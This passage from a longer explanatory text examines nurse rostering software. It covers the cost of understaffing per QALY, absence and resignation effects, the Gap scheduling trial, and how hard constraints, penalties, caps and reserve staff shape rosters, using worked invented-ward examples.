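The simulation's estimates of deaths come from the earlier study, so they aren't separate evidence that short staffing kills. If staffing has the lowest plausible effect on deaths, the high plan would cost about £27,000 for each life saved instead of £8,653. The simulation also assumes that hospitals can recruit the nurses they want to roster, which many English hospitals can't, and that the scoring tool measures need correctly. If the tool understates the workload, as Allen and colleagues' study suggests, all three plans are short of staff more often than the table shows.

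An earlier model by Harper and colleagues found that rostering more nurses than the average need saved money. Saville and colleagues trace the disagreement largely to Harper's assumption that a hospital always finds and pays for the staff it needs. A vendor can make a lean roster look cheap or expensive by changing that assumption, so a buyer should ask what fill rate a product assumes and compare it with the hospital's own.

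### The cost of a healthy year of life

Health economists compare treatments by their cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY), one year of life in full health. *Cost-effectiveness of eliminating hospital understaffing by nursing staff* (Saville, Jones and colleagues, 2025) applies this measure to nurse staffing, using the same 626,313 admissions as the 2024 study. It estimates the cost of raising staffing to the ward's average on every day it fell short, and the number of deaths this would prevent.

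Filling the staffing gaps would cost £197 per admission and prevent 6,527 of the 31,885 deaths. Each survivor would gain an average of 6.82 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), at a staff cost of £2,778 per QALY. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on value for money, has described £10,000 per QALY as exceptional value. If the survivors were mostly over 80, the cost per QALY would be £5,466. Filling the gaps with agency staff, who prevent fewer deaths, would cost between £7,320 and £14,639 per QALY, depending on their rates.

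Saville and colleagues also report that ending understaffing would save £4,728 per QALY if shorter stays are counted. That figure is much less reliable because it depends on an estimate that patients whose first days were all short of registered nurses stayed 69% longer. In Japan, the matched patients who were short of nurses stayed only 6% longer. A hospital would be safer leaving this saving out.

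They estimated that improving staffing only for the patients who were sickest on arrival would cost £9,848 per QALY, compared with £3,820 for less acute patients. Extra nurses may not be able to save the sickest patients, but they may save a stable patient who develops a complication overnight by noticing it in time. The groups are hard to compare directly, but the result is a reason to be careful with formulas that give nearly all the weight to critical care.

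### From a study to a penalty in another country

The penalty for a missing nurse can be set at the cost of the shift, multiplied by the value of a QALY and divided by the cost of gaining one by filling shifts. Saville and colleagues estimate that last cost at £3,532 for registered nurses alone. If a QALY is worth £10,000, the harm from a missing nurse is valued at about 2.8 times the cost of the shift. If the true effect is 3% a day instead of 7.9%, gaining a QALY costs roughly £9,300 and the multiple falls to about 1.1.

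On the invented ward, where a shift costs $600, those multiples give penalties of about $1,700 and $650 for each missing nurse. Suppose the hospital can fill 60% of call-ins and counts a cost of $100 for each shift it cancels or adds at short notice.

| Nurses rostered | Labour cost alone | With $650 per missing nurse | With $1,700 per missing nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $3,915 | $4,139 | $4,433 |
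| 7 | $3,990 | $4,104 | $4,188 |
| 8 | $4,020 | $4,150 | $4,150 |

The software rosters seven nurses instead of six with the smaller penalty, and eight with the larger one. The choice between the 2018 and 2024 estimates therefore changes the roster on this ward by one nurse a day, but both estimates support rostering more than six.

If a penalty like this is used in another country, the percentage increase in risk is probably the most transferable part, because hospitals in several countries have found increases of a few per cent. It should be multiplied by the local death rate, so that the same missing nurse gets a larger penalty on a ward for frail patients than on one where hardly anyone dies. The estimates can't be used for maternity and children's wards, because Needleman and Zaranko both excluded them and the harm there may take forms other than death.

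An earlier analysis of North American studies found that each added nurse helps less when a ward already has many. English wards have fewer registered nurses than wards in many richer health systems, so an English figure could overstate the benefit on a generously staffed ward. However, the hospital Needleman studied was well staffed and still had more deaths after understaffed shifts, so the benefit doesn't disappear.

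Monetary values should be based on local figures, because wages and the amount a health system will pay for a year of life vary from place to place. Saville and colleagues also warn that their results may not hold where hospitals are funded differently.

A hospital can't easily check the result against its own deaths. The 2018 study had three years of data on more than 138,000 patients, and its 3% estimate still had a range of 1% to 6%. Late or missed vital-sign checks are far more common than deaths, and many hospitals already record them electronically. If checks are late or missed on shifts the formula treats as adequately staffed, the staffing target is too low, and the hospital can find that out within weeks.

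## Counting the costs that return to the employer

Some of the costs that a wage-only objective leaves out are still paid by the hospital. When a nurse resigns over her shifts, the hospital has to recruit and train another one. A hospital that cares only about its own budget might refuse to add a penalty for patients' lost years of life, because it doesn't pay for them, but it would still need to count the cost of replacing nurses to minimize its own spending.

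Other costs never return to the employer. If a nurse misses a rent payment because of a cancelled shift but stays in the job, the hospital is no worse off. Better accounting won't help her, because the hospital's accounts are already correct. Many harms involve both kinds of cost.

| What the roster does | Cost that returns to the hospital | Cost that stays with staff or patients |
|---|---|---|
| Cancels a shift at short notice | Resignations | Lost pay, wasted childcare |
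| Brings a nurse back after a short rest | Cover for sick leave | Lost sleep, less time at home |
| Leaves the ward one nurse short | Longer stays, if the hospital gets a fixed sum per patient | Pain, disability and deaths |

The way a hospital earns its money affects the split. A hospital that charges by the day may even gain from longer stays.

### Absence that depends on the roster

Staffing calculations often treat absence as a fixed percentage. Griffiths and colleagues' simulation, for example, removed 3% of nurses however many were rostered. *Nursevendor Problem* (Green, Savin and Savva, 2013) tested that assumption with data from a large urban hospital's emergency department. The pattern of absence there suggested that nurses missed work more often when they expected a heavier workload.

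The title refers to the newsvendor problem, in which a seller has to buy newspapers before knowing how many customers will come, and risks either unsold papers or lost sales. A hospital choosing its baseline staffing has a similar problem, except that some of the nurses it rosters will be absent, and how many are absent depends on how many it rosters.

Let n be the number of nurses on the roster and a(n) the share who are absent. If the share is fixed at a, one more nurse adds 1 − a nurses to the ward on average. If absence falls as the roster grows, she adds

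1 − a(n + 1) + n × [a(n) − a(n + 1)].

The last term counts colleagues who would have missed a heavier shift but now come in. If absence falls from 10% with ten nurses scheduled to 8% with eleven, scheduling the eleventh adds an average of 0.92 + 0.2 = 1.12 nurses to the shift.

Suppose a ward needs 12 nurses on every shift and its rules require it to roster at least 10. Each rostered nurse costs $600, whether she works or takes paid sick leave, and the ward can always fill a gap with overtime at $650.

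| Nurses rostered | Cost if 10% are always absent | True absence | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $7,950 | 10% | $7,950 |
| 11 | $7,965 | 8% | $7,822 |
| 12 | $7,980 | 6% | $7,668 |

Software that assumes a fixed 10% absence rate rosters ten nurses, because each extra nurse seems to lose $15. At the true costs, rostering twelve would save $282 a shift. Green and colleagues also find in their model that a hospital rosters too few nurses if it ignores the link between workload and absence.

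The hospital would struggle to notice this mistake. While it rosters ten nurses, 10% are absent, as the software predicts. If the hospital lowered the minimum to nine and absence rose to 12%, updating the software's absence rate would make an extra nurse look like even worse value.

The data in *Nursevendor Problem* come from a single department, though. *Nurse Absenteeism and Staffing Strategies for Hospital Inpatient Units*, which uses data from several units of two hospitals, stresses how much absence rates differ between individual nurses. If a few nurses account for most of the absence, adding a colleague to the shift may not improve their attendance. *Nurse Staffing Under Absenteeism* (Ryu and Jiang, 2025) presents a newer model in which attendance can again depend on the number of nurses staffed. The model is designed to find staffing levels that work well under a range of plausible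 absence patterns, which suits a hospital that suspects staffing affects attendance but can't measure the effect well.

### Resignations

The best evidence on schedules and resignations among nurses comes from home health care. In *I Quit*, Bergman, David and Song (2021) studied 1,182 full-time nurses at one of the five largest American home health companies between 2016 and early 2019. The nurses learned each day's visits only the evening before. Their salaries didn't fall in quiet weeks, so lost income can't explain the results.

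Bergman and colleagues measured volatility as the standard deviation of a nurse's daily visits over the past 28 days, divided by the average. A typical nurse made 4.3 visits a day with a standard deviation of 1.5, or a volatility of about 0.35. They call a month highly volatile if the figure is about 0.44, a fairly ordinary amount of disruption that for the same nurse means a standard deviation of 1.9 visits.

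During the study, 479 of the nurses quit. Comparing their workloads with those of the nurses who stayed could mislead, because a manager may move patients away from a nurse who has given notice. So the researchers looked at days when a nurse's colleagues took paid time off. When one colleague was away, the others made about 4% more visits that day, whether or not they were thinking of leaving.

By this estimate, one highly volatile month raises a nurse's chance of quitting within the year from 28% to 36%, an increase of about a quarter. *I Quit* appeared in a journal under the same title in 2023. Basiouny (2023) gives the increase as 20% in an article about the study for the Wharton business school.

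The size of this effect is much less certain than its direction. A simple comparison of nurses with more and less volatile schedules gives effects only 3% to 7% as large. That comparison may hide most of the harm, since managers may change the schedules of nurses who are leaving. But the larger estimate relies on colleagues' days off, which also mean more work, and nurses may resent the extra visits more than the unevenness. Dividing by the average, as Bergman and colleagues do, doesn't rule that out.

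They also simulated three ways of making schedules steadier with the same visits.

| Rule | Volatility | Daily chance of quitting |
|---|---|---|
| Share each day's visits equally among full-time nurses on duty | −20% | −11% |
| Spread each nurse's visits evenly over her working week | −34% | −16% |
| Pass visits above the branch's usual daily number to part-time nurses | −11% | −5% |

A scheduling program could apply any of these rules without the company hiring anyone. The gains in practice would be smaller, because the simulation started with a complete list of visits, while real patients cancel or leave hospital unexpectedly. Each patient might also see more nurses, or get a visit on the wrong day for their treatment.

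### How many resignations cancel a saving

Bergman and colleagues put the cost of replacing a home health nurse at 20% of her annual salary, or $15,174 at the average wage they cite, $75,870. The percentage comes from a 2012 paper by Heather Boushey and Sarah Jane Glynn for the Center for American Progress, a think tank that campaigns for paid leave and other worker benefits. A high cost of turnover helps the think tank's case. The paper also covers many occupations, so it is weak evidence about hospital nurses. A hospital may pay considerably more if it needs agency cover until a new nurse can work alone.

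At the 28% quitting rate in Bergman and colleagues' data, turnover among registered nurses costs the home health care industry about $730 million a year. They put the cost at over $2.5 billion by multiplying the $15,174 by all 169,630 nurses, which would be correct only if every nurse left every year.

A hospital can divide the yearly saving by the cost of replacing a nurse to find how many extra resignations would cancel the saving. The table shows the result for the ward with six to eight nurses, where the software's choices saved $30 or $75 a day compared with a planner who always rostered seven. The last column assumes that a hospital nurse costs about four times as much to replace.

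| Saving from the software | Per year | Resignations that cancel it at $15,174 each | At $60,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight nurses instead of seven, every call-in filled | $10,950 | 0.7 a year | 0.2 a year |
| Six nurses instead of seven, 60% of call-ins filled | $27,375 | 1.8 a year | 0.5 a year |

Rostering eight nurses leads to 292 more cancelled shifts a year than rostering seven. At the lower replacement cost, the saving disappears if about one in 400 of those cancellations makes a nurse resign.

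On a ward of 30 nurses, 0.7 extra resignations a year means that each nurse's chance of quitting rises by 2.4 percentage points. Bergman and colleagues' main estimate for a single volatile month is three times that. Under the plain comparison, a rise of 2.4 points would take roughly five to eleven volatile months. A saving this small is therefore doubtful on either estimate if the cancellations go on all year, but nobody has measured how closely a cancelled hospital shift resembles an uneven week of home visits.

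### Sales per worker

Tired or annoyed staff may also do less while at work. Restaurants can measure this because each server's bills show what the customers bought. In *Call to Duty*, Kamalahmadi, Yu and Zhou (2021) analysed 1,444,044 transactions at 25 restaurants of an American chain. They distinguished between shifts that servers learned about at short notice, mostly two days ahead, and changes that managers made on the day.

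When a manager asked a server to stay past the end of a shift, the bills at that server's tables fell by 4.4% on average. Servers put less effort into suggesting extra or more expensive dishes, according to INFORMS's *New Research Shows Unpredictable Work Schedules Impact Restaurant Revenue* (2021), a press release from the journal's publisher. According to the release, there is also a large difference between short notice and no notice. A restaurant's scheduling objective should therefore penalize keeping someone late more than changing a shift two days ahead.

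A 4.4% fall in sales can still cost a restaurant less than having nobody to serve the tables, and the restaurant can see that loss in its revenue. If a nurse who has to stay late does a little less for each patient, most of the loss falls on the patients and doesn't appear on any bill.

The Gap trial gives stronger evidence because it changed schedules deliberately. *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial, which ran in 28 stores around San Francisco and Chicago from November 2015 to August 2016. The researchers randomly assigned 25 of the stores. The other three had helped develop the changes and stayed in the treatment group, so 19 stores made the changes and nine did not.

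Just before the trial, Gap told all its American stores to publish schedules two weeks ahead and to stop using on-call shifts. Both groups followed these rules, so the trial can't show what they achieved. The 19 stores were to add five things:

- an app that let staff swap shifts without going through a manager
- standard start and finish times
- core schedules, with the same days and times for each person every week
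- a soft guarantee of at least 20 hours a week for a core team of part-timers
- extra staff at times when the researchers' analysis found a store short, which applied to 13 of the 19.

The scheduling software stayed the same. Managers who made the changes usually had to override part or all of its schedules.

*Doing Well by Doing Good* (Kesavan, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) reports that sales rose by 3.3% and labour fell by 1.8%, which raised sales per hour of work by 5.1%. The 2018 report gave a 7% rise in median sales. The later figures are safer to use because they compare stores by their assigned group, whether or not managers followed the plan.

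Many managers made only some of the changes. Each change was voluntary, according to Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers’ productivity*. Two of the 19 stores never used the 20-hour guarantee. The others gave it to 77 people in total, and in the median store it covered 4% of part-timers. Staff were no more likely to be scheduled for the same days each week. In the weeks with the changes, 41% of shifts started or ended at least 15 minutes earlier or later than the published time, compared with 46% in other weeks.

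Equitable Growth reports that the estimated productivity gain rises from 5.1% to 16.4% after adjusting for how far each store complied. The higher figure depends on how well the researchers could measure compliance, so an employer drawing up a budget should use 5.1%.

Staff didn't gain in every way. Williams and colleagues found that staff were scheduled for nearly an hour less in weeks with the changes, and about half of the part-timers wanted more hours. Some of Gap's labour saving may therefore have been wages that staff wanted, although Equitable Growth attributes the saving to less lateness and denies that it came from cutting scheduled hours.

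Overall turnover also stayed the same, though fewer experienced staff left. This suggests that volatility does not have a very large effect on resignations, but the trial was short and made schedules only a little steadier. It tested five changes together, so nobody knows which one raised sales, and it covered only a small number of stores whose managers had volunteered. The study's funders included Gap and two organisations that favour stable schedules, Equitable Growth and the Center for Popular Democracy.

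### Why employers leave these costs out

If these costs are real, a company that wanted only profit should already count them. Bergman told Knowledge at Wharton, in *How to avoid burnout for shift workers*, that he thinks companies are "not internalizing" the effect on turnover. The interviews with Gap's managers suggest several reasons for this.

One problem is that the saving and the cost appear in different budgets. Gap's headquarters gave each store a weekly allowance of hours. When a store went over, headquarters emailed the whole district with that store's name in red. Store managers usually got 8 to 12 hours to train a new employee, and all of them thought this was too little. New staff then marked down the wrong clothes or left security tags on purchases, but nobody counted those mistakes as a cost of the schedule. Nobody tracked the time managers spent on scheduling either, which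 fell from three days to four hours at one large store. A hospital has the same problem if the ward's budget pays for shifts and another department pays for recruitment.

Short horizons make this worse because a payroll cut improves this quarter's results, while customers and experienced staff leave later. Marshall Fisher of the Wharton School, quoted by Williams and colleagues, describes retailers cutting payroll in the last three weeks of a quarter to meet a profit promise and persuading themselves that service won't suffer.

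The loss can also go unnoticed in the data, because retailers often base this year's staffing on last year's sales, which thin staffing may already have reduced. When Gap's store managers complained about the software's schedules, some people at headquarters dismissed the complaints as "emotional scheduling", an idea that software vendors had promoted. Yet customer traffic explained only 30% of the variation in weekly payroll hours. Headquarters caused some of the rest, partly through executives' visits. One store had four days' notice of a visit and had to add 100 to 150 hours of work. Charging those hours to the executives' own budget might prevent such late additions, which no penalty in the software would do.

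Employers also have good reasons for doubt. The evidence comes from one emergency department, one home health company, one restaurant chain and 28 clothes shops. A wage saving is certain and immediate, and a hospital can reasonably ask whether results from clothes shops apply to its wards. Even Gap drew mixed conclusions. When the study ended, Gap shortened the required notice from two weeks to ten days, except in stores under San Francisco's scheduling law. But it later moved towards offering extra hours to existing staff before hiring new people.

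### Nurses who can't leave

Counting the cost of resignations can make the software treat some people worse. If the objective includes each nurse's predicted chance of quitting, the cheapest roster would give steady shifts to a nurse with three job offers and cancelled shifts to a nurse whose visa ties her to the hospital. The second nurse is much less likely to quit, so upsetting her costs the hospital almost nothing.

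Employers could feasibly make the predictions that such an objective needs. *The Role of Schedule Volatility in Home Health Nursing Turnover* measured volatility from the daily visit logs of full-time and part-time nurses. Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes the research as a straightforward way to flag nurses whose schedules put them at risk of quitting. The researchers want to help those nurses, and they point out that some people like more variety than others. But a hospital that put the same flags into a cost objective would reward nurses for being able to leave. Using one average resignation cost for every nurse avoids this.

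Counting only the costs that return to the employer leaves out the harm to nurses who stay. If one cancelled shift in 1,000 leads to a resignation, at $15,174 per replacement, that adds about $15 to the cost of each cancellation, and the software still rosters eight nurses. Adding the earlier $100 for the harm to the nurse reduces the roster to seven. The hospital can add both amounts without double counting, because the $15 is the hospital's loss and the $100 is the nurse's.

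## Choosing hard limits, penalties and spare staff

A hospital that has put a price on a cancelled shift or a missing nurse still has to decide how its software should use that price. For some harms, it may prefer a rule that doesn't depend on a price. Designers have five main options, written below for a roster x. L(x) is the roster's labour cost, hᵢ(x) is the harm to one nurse or shift, such as refused requests or unfilled places, and H(x) is the sum of those harms.

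| Option | What the software does |
|---|---|
| Hard constraint | Minimises L(x), using only rosters in which every hᵢ(x) is within a fixed limit |
| Weighted penalty | Minimises L(x) + w × H(x) |
| Strict order | Finds the smallest possible H(x), then minimises L(x) among the rosters that achieve it |
| Cap | Minimises L(x), using only rosters with H(x) ≤ ε |
| Worst-treated term | Minimises L(x) + w × the largest hᵢ(x) |

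A cap is mathematically a kind of hard constraint, but it limits only the total harm and lets the software distribute that harm among nurses or shifts. An ordinary hard constraint protects each nurse or shift separately.

Real programs mix these options, sometimes within a single rule. The system that Meier and colleagues built for doctors can require 24 hours between two night duties and penalise gaps of less than 72 hours, with a heavier penalty for gaps of less than 48 hours.

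### Repairing the invented ward

On the invented ward where the hospital can fill only 60% of call-ins, the cost-only objective rostered six nurses and left the ward 0.28 nurses short on average. Suppose the objective now adds $1,000 for each place that stays unfilled and $100 for each cancelled shift or filled call-in, which is in line with the earlier estimates of harm to patients and nurses. Nobody pays these charges; they only affect which roster the software picks. The total for six nurses is

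3,915 + 0.28 × 1,000 + 0.42 × 100 = $4,237.

| Nurses rostered | Labour cost | Unfilled places per day | Cancellations and filled call-ins per day | Total with charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $3,915 | 0.28 | 0.42 | $4,237 |
| 7 | $3,990 | 0.08 | 0.62 | $4,132 |
| 8 | $4,020 | 0 | 1.30 | $4,150 |

The software now rosters seven. If u is the charge for an unfilled place and c is the charge for a cancellation or filled call-in, seven is the cheapest choice whenever

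375 + c < u < 375 + 8.5c.

With c at $100, that means any u between $475 and $1,225, so the hospital doesn't need to estimate the harm to patients precisely. The next table shows how many nurses the software rosters under other charges.

| Charge per unfilled place | $50 per change | $100 per change | $200 per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| $1,000 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| $1,500 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
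| $2,500 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Setting the charge for changes too high can hurt patients. If an unfilled place costs $1,000 and a change costs more than $625, the software goes back to scheduling six nurses, because a larger roster leads to more cancellations.

The charges also remove the jump in the original example from eight nurses to six at a fill rate of 80%. With charges of $1,000 and $100, seven nurses is the cheapest choice at any fill rate above zero. An unfilled place now adds more to the score than a filled one, so the score no longer improves when calls to staff go unanswered.

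A cap gives the same roster without putting a price on anything. If the hospital allows at most 0.1 unfilled places a day on average, six nurses are too few, so the software rosters seven, which cost less than eight. A charge for unfilled places alone leads to six nurses below $375 and eight above it, so it could not single out seven. If the fill rate fell below 50%, seven nurses would break the cap and the software would roster eight. The cap also applies only to the average, so with seven nurses rostered the ward is still one nurse short on about one day in twelve.

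### What each option suits and how it can fail

Hard constraints suit rules that no saving should override, such as the qualifications for a role or the minimum rest between shifts. The objective has no term for the effect of these rules, but a designer can measure it by loosening one and running the program again. *Proactive On-call Scheduling during a Seasonal Epidemic* (El-Rifai, Garaix and Xie, 2018) did this with a model of an emergency department in Lille, France, during a month-long epidemic. In a moderate epidemic, raising the penalty for a missing member of staff from 1.5 to 2.5 times the cost of a regular duty cut the expected shortage from 21 duties to 8.7. Then tripling the penalty only cut it to 6.3. The remaining shortage came from the rule that staff must have 36 consecutive hours off each week, which the model also applied to time spent on call. Relaxing the rule for on-call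 duties cut the shortage to zero. A department in this position needs more staff or a deliberate decision about the rest rule, because a heavier penalty won't fill those duties.

Too many hard constraints can make it impossible for the software to produce a roster. The cardiology department that uses Meier's system is so short of doctors that it often can't staff every duty itself. The model therefore allows any duty to stay open and, for most ward minimums, penalizes shortfalls instead of forbidding them. Doctors from other departments or expensive outside staff usually cover the gaps.

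Weighted penalties don't have this problem, and they suit harms that a hospital would accept in small amounts. But the software will break the rule whenever doing so saves more than the penalty. Managers can treat compensation payments the same way. In an orthopaedics department that Meier and colleagues studied, a collective agreement limits doctors to four night duties and two weekends a month, and a breach triggers compensation. Their model allows breaches only in exceptional cases, but a manager looking only at the budget might see the compensation as the price of a fifth night.

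Such payments may not make up for the harm. *Counting Hours, Counting Losses* (2025) simulated workers with unpredictable schedules and found that extra pay for sudden changes helped them but did not replace advance notice. At the same income, the simulated workers were better off financially when they knew their shifts in advance. An employer that sets the penalty equal to the fee it pays will therefore probably underestimate the harm.

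Adding up penalties also assumes that enough of one benefit can make up for any harm. Böðvarsdóttir, Smet and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving compromise solutions in nurse rostering by using automatically estimated acceptance thresholds*, cite this as a serious limitation of weighted sums, along with their tendency to produce rosters that do well on some aims and badly on others. General penalties can also work against the nurses they are meant to protect. For example, a penalty for isolated working days counts against a roster even when the nurse asked for a single working day between days off.

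Ranking aims in a strict order avoids having to decide how much of one is worth how much of another, and it makes sense when no amount of one aim could justify giving up any of another. But it also means that the smallest gain on the first aim outweighs any loss on the second. On the invented ward, putting unfilled places first gives eight nurses and 1.3 cancellations a day, while putting cancellations and call-ins first gives six nurses and the most unfilled places, so neither order gives the intermediate level of seven nurses.

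Böðvarsdóttir and colleagues make the order of priority less strict by setting a threshold for each aim, beyond which the program need not improve it. The program uses the ward's data to estimate what level is realistically achievable for each aim. It then goes through the aims in order of priority and makes each threshold a hard constraint, after checking that some roster can still meet it. If the threshold were 0.1 unfilled places and the next aim were to make as few changes as possible, the invented ward would get seven nurses. In a Danish case with 13 aims, the program took a few minutes to find rosters that met the thresholds or came close. However, a threshold based on what a ward can achieve may be too lenient if the ward already has too few nurses.

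Caps suit managers who can say how much shortage they would tolerate but not how many extra night shifts they would accept to avoid one missing nurse. Reducing the shortage further below the cap doesn't improve the schedule's score, and the software may meet the cap in a way nobody intended. For example, *Bi-Objective Receding-Horizon Scheduling of Nurses and Hospital Service Robots* capped the weighted total of missing nursing cover and missing robot services at 60 points for an artificial hospital with 20 nurses.

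| | Missing nursing cover | Missing robot services | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses only | 39.3 | 20.2 | 59.5 |
| Nurses and robots scheduled together | 47.3 | 6.4 | 53.7 |

Robots reduced the total shortage by 10%, but the nursing shortage rose by 20%. The schedules with and without robots both met the cap because it applied only to the total, so completed robot tasks, such as transport, could offset missing nurses. A hospital that cared more about nursing would need to cap the nursing shortage separately or give it a much higher weight.

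The last option, a term for the worst-treated nurse, stops the software from giving one person all the bad shifts, but it can make everyone else worse off. The next table compares three invented rosters for five nurses using four measures that a program could minimise.

| Refused requests per nurse | Total | Most for any nurse | Gap between most and fewest | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
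| 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 20 |
| 3, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 16 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 15 | 3 | 0 | 45 |

The total is the same for the first and second rosters, and the worst-treated term is the same for the second and third, even though the third refuses almost twice as many requests. Minimising the gap favours the third, although it leaves four nurses worse off than the second does and nobody better off. Squaring gives the most sensible answer here, but it makes the optimisation harder. Fuchs and colleagues found all of these approaches except the plain total in the hospital literature, where they are often combined with other aims. Another method they describe minimises the heaviest workload first, then the next heaviest, and so on. Applied to refused requests, it would also choose the second roster.

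### Reading a trade-off curve

Before setting a cap, a hospital can run the program with several caps and plot a trade-off curve showing how much each one worsens the other objectives. The nurse and robot model suits this because it scores shortage separately from burden, which covers workloads and the running of the robots. In a test on an artificial hospital with 30 nurses, the model first found the lowest possible burden. The cap on shortage was then lowered in steps, and the model minimised burden again at each step.

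| Cap on shortage | Shortage reached | Burden |
|---|---|---|
| 117.8 | 117.8 | 67.4 |
| 100.1 | 95.9 | 67.4 |
| 82.4 | 77.0 | 71.1 |
| 70.7 | 68.3 | 71.3 |

The first reduction, from 118 to 96, does not increase the burden. Several rosters tie for the lowest burden, and a program that minimises burden alone may not pick the one with the least shortage. A hospital therefore has no reason to choose the roster in the first row. To avoid unnecessary shortage, the developers solve each problem twice. They first find the lowest burden that the cap allows, then minimise shortage without letting the burden rise.

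After that, reducing the shortage further adds burden. Cutting the shortage from 96 to 77 adds 3.7 points of burden, or about 0.19 for each point of shortage avoided. Cutting it from 77 to 68 adds only 0.15 points. This is surprising, because a program usually starts with the improvements that add the least burden. The program ran out of time on the third row, so there may be a roster with a similar shortage and less burden. On these figures, a manager willing to accept any extra burden should probably choose the roster with a shortage of 68.

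Cutting shortage by about 42% raised burden by 3.5% on average in test hospitals with 20 nurses and by 14% in those with 45. The program reached its time limit on all the larger hospitals, so the 14% may be too high.

The burden score is hard to interpret because it combines strain on staff with the robots' energy use and charging, which are operating costs. A roster's score could improve because the robots used less electricity, even if nurses worked more nights. In a test on another artificial hospital, giving more weight to fairness raised the number of night shifts from three to five and the penalty for disliked assignments from 5 to 15. A hospital should plot the burden on nurses separately and count the electricity as a cost.

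A curve is more useful for setting a policy than for choosing each month's roster. Böðvarsdóttir and colleagues describe earlier methods that offered managers up to a hundred rosters, or produced as many as 2,000, and doubt that people can compare so many. A hospital could instead draw the curve, agree on a cap, and redraw the curve only when staffing or demand changes.

### Penalties for changing a published roster

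When a nurse falls ill, a program that simply looks for the best new roster may move a dozen people to fill one gap. A stability penalty discourages this by charging for every difference from the published roster. Doneda, Smet and colleagues (2024), in *Robust personnel rostering*, charge different amounts for different kinds of change. For each nurse, the penalty is

daily wage × (0.1 × reserve duties turned into shifts + 1 × shifts moved + 1.5 × days off lost or added).

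The program therefore calls in reserve staff if it can, otherwise moves people who are already working, and cancels a day off only as a last resort. But the penalty rises with wages, so here too a flat penalty for each type of change would be fairer to low-paid staff.

Gross (2018), in *Preference-based physician scheduling in hospitals*, tested how heavy the penalty for changing a roster should be, using data from an anaesthesiology department at a German university hospital. Gross simulated 50 sets of unexpected absences over 28 days and updated the roster each day with a low, medium or high penalty. The low penalty led to a huge number of changes, but the new rosters covered more duties, followed training plans better and granted more of the doctors' preferences. The high penalty kept the roster stable but met those aims less well. Gross recommends a medium or high penalty because someone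 has to tell every affected doctor about a change, but warns that a very high one could leave too few doctors on duty. Schedulers should therefore set a minimum level of cover, or penalise gaps in cover heavily enough to outweigh the penalty for changes.

Stability also saves time for the person who approves the roster. At Yamanashi, Nabeshima and colleagues keep as much of the old roster as possible, partly so that the head nurse has less to review.

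A penalty on the total number of roster changes can still leave one obliging nurse with most of them. *Fair shift change penalization scheme for nurse rescheduling problems* (Wolbeck, Kliewer and Marques, 2020) presents a penalty meant to share the changes fairly. Managers can also get around any stability penalty by publishing the roster later, since the software counts changes only after publication. A hard constraint on the publication date prevents this.

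### Spare staff

With enough spare staff, a hospital can cope with many absences and busy days without changing anyone's shifts. It can roster more nurses than it expects to need, as in the high baseline plan that Griffiths and colleagues simulated, or keep some reserve nurses, who stay at home unless the hospital calls them in. Researchers call a roster robust if it needs few changes when things go wrong.

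Doneda and colleagues asked how accurately a hospital would have to predict absences to make good use of reserves. They simulated a ward of 35 nurses over four weeks, with each nurse absent on 2.64% of days. The objective added a penalty for every reserve duty below that day's target. They set the targets using simulated predictions of varying accuracy, and compared the results with putting one, two, three or four nurses on reserve every day.

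When all nurses had the same skills, even fairly poor predictions of absence worked better than one reserve a day, because a false alarm about one nurse still put someone on reserve who could cover for another. Predictions worked less well when the ward had head nurses, nurses, caretakers and trainees. A reserve duty cost a tenth of the person's wage, so the program gave reserve duties to the lowest-paid staff first. Caretakers and trainees can't stand in for a nurse, so the program had to change more shifts and days off. Even a perfect forecast of how many people would be absent did worse than four reserves a day. A separate reserve target for each skill would stop the program from filling reserve duties with people who can't do the missing work.

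The simulation also used a fixed absence rate, so it could underestimate the value of adding nurses if attendance depends on staffing, as in the model by Ryu and Jiang.

El-Rifai's study compared rosters with and without on-call duties in a moderate epidemic. At the highest charge for a shortage, both left about six duties uncovered, but labour cost was about 10% lower with on-call duties. Staff worked about 276 duties over the month instead of 338. They were also on call for 119 duties, and the hospital called them in for only 66. In the model, an on-call duty that ends without a call costs a quarter of a regular duty. That may not cover the harm, because research cited by Doneda and colleagues found that being on call affects people's well-being even when nobody calls. An objective that counts only call-ins will miss the other 53 duties. Meier's internal medicine department handles this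 with a hard limit of four backup duties a month for each doctor.

The cost of a cancelled shift also affects whether reserves look cheap. The invented ward needs a seventh nurse on half of all days. If the hospital rosters her and cancels her shift without pay when it doesn't need her, she costs $300 a day on average. If it puts her on reserve, paying her $600 when it calls her in and $60 when it doesn't, she costs $330. She faces a late decision on half of all days under either arrangement, so the $100 charge for changes adds the same amount to both. The software will therefore roster her and cancel shifts as needed. Reserve duty would be cheaper if the hospital had to pay her more than $60 for a cancelled shift.

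### Fairness over several months

A roster for one month can rarely be completely fair, because there are too few weekends and too many rules. Gross found that this unfairness did not even out over 24 months when a program granted as many preferences as possible each month. The program kept favouring the same doctors, apparently because the solver's search method favours some doctors whenever several rosters are equally good.

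The remedy is to carry a score forward. Gross gives each doctor a satisfaction score between 0 and 1 based on how well the latest roster met that doctor's preferences, and averages it with the past:

new score = a × this month's satisfaction + (1 − a) × old score.

The number a sets how quickly past months lose their influence on a doctor's score. With a at 0.5, a doctor whose old score was 0.8 and who scores 0.4 in a bad month drops to 0.6, and the next roster gives that doctor's requests more weight. The method worked best when the program updated the score while building the roster rather than afterwards.

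The score made almost no difference on the hospital's real data, because doctors in that department avoided asking for the same duties. It helped only when Gross generated data with conflicting requests. A hospital should therefore check how often requests conflict before adding such a score, though staff may be holding back requests they expect to lose.

Fair treatment of requests can also conflict with an equal workload. Some doctors ask for more night duties than others, so granting every request gives some doctors more nights than others. Gross added a second score for past workload and found that the score evened out duties most when doctors made few requests. When a hospital can't have both kinds of fairness, it has to decide which matters more.

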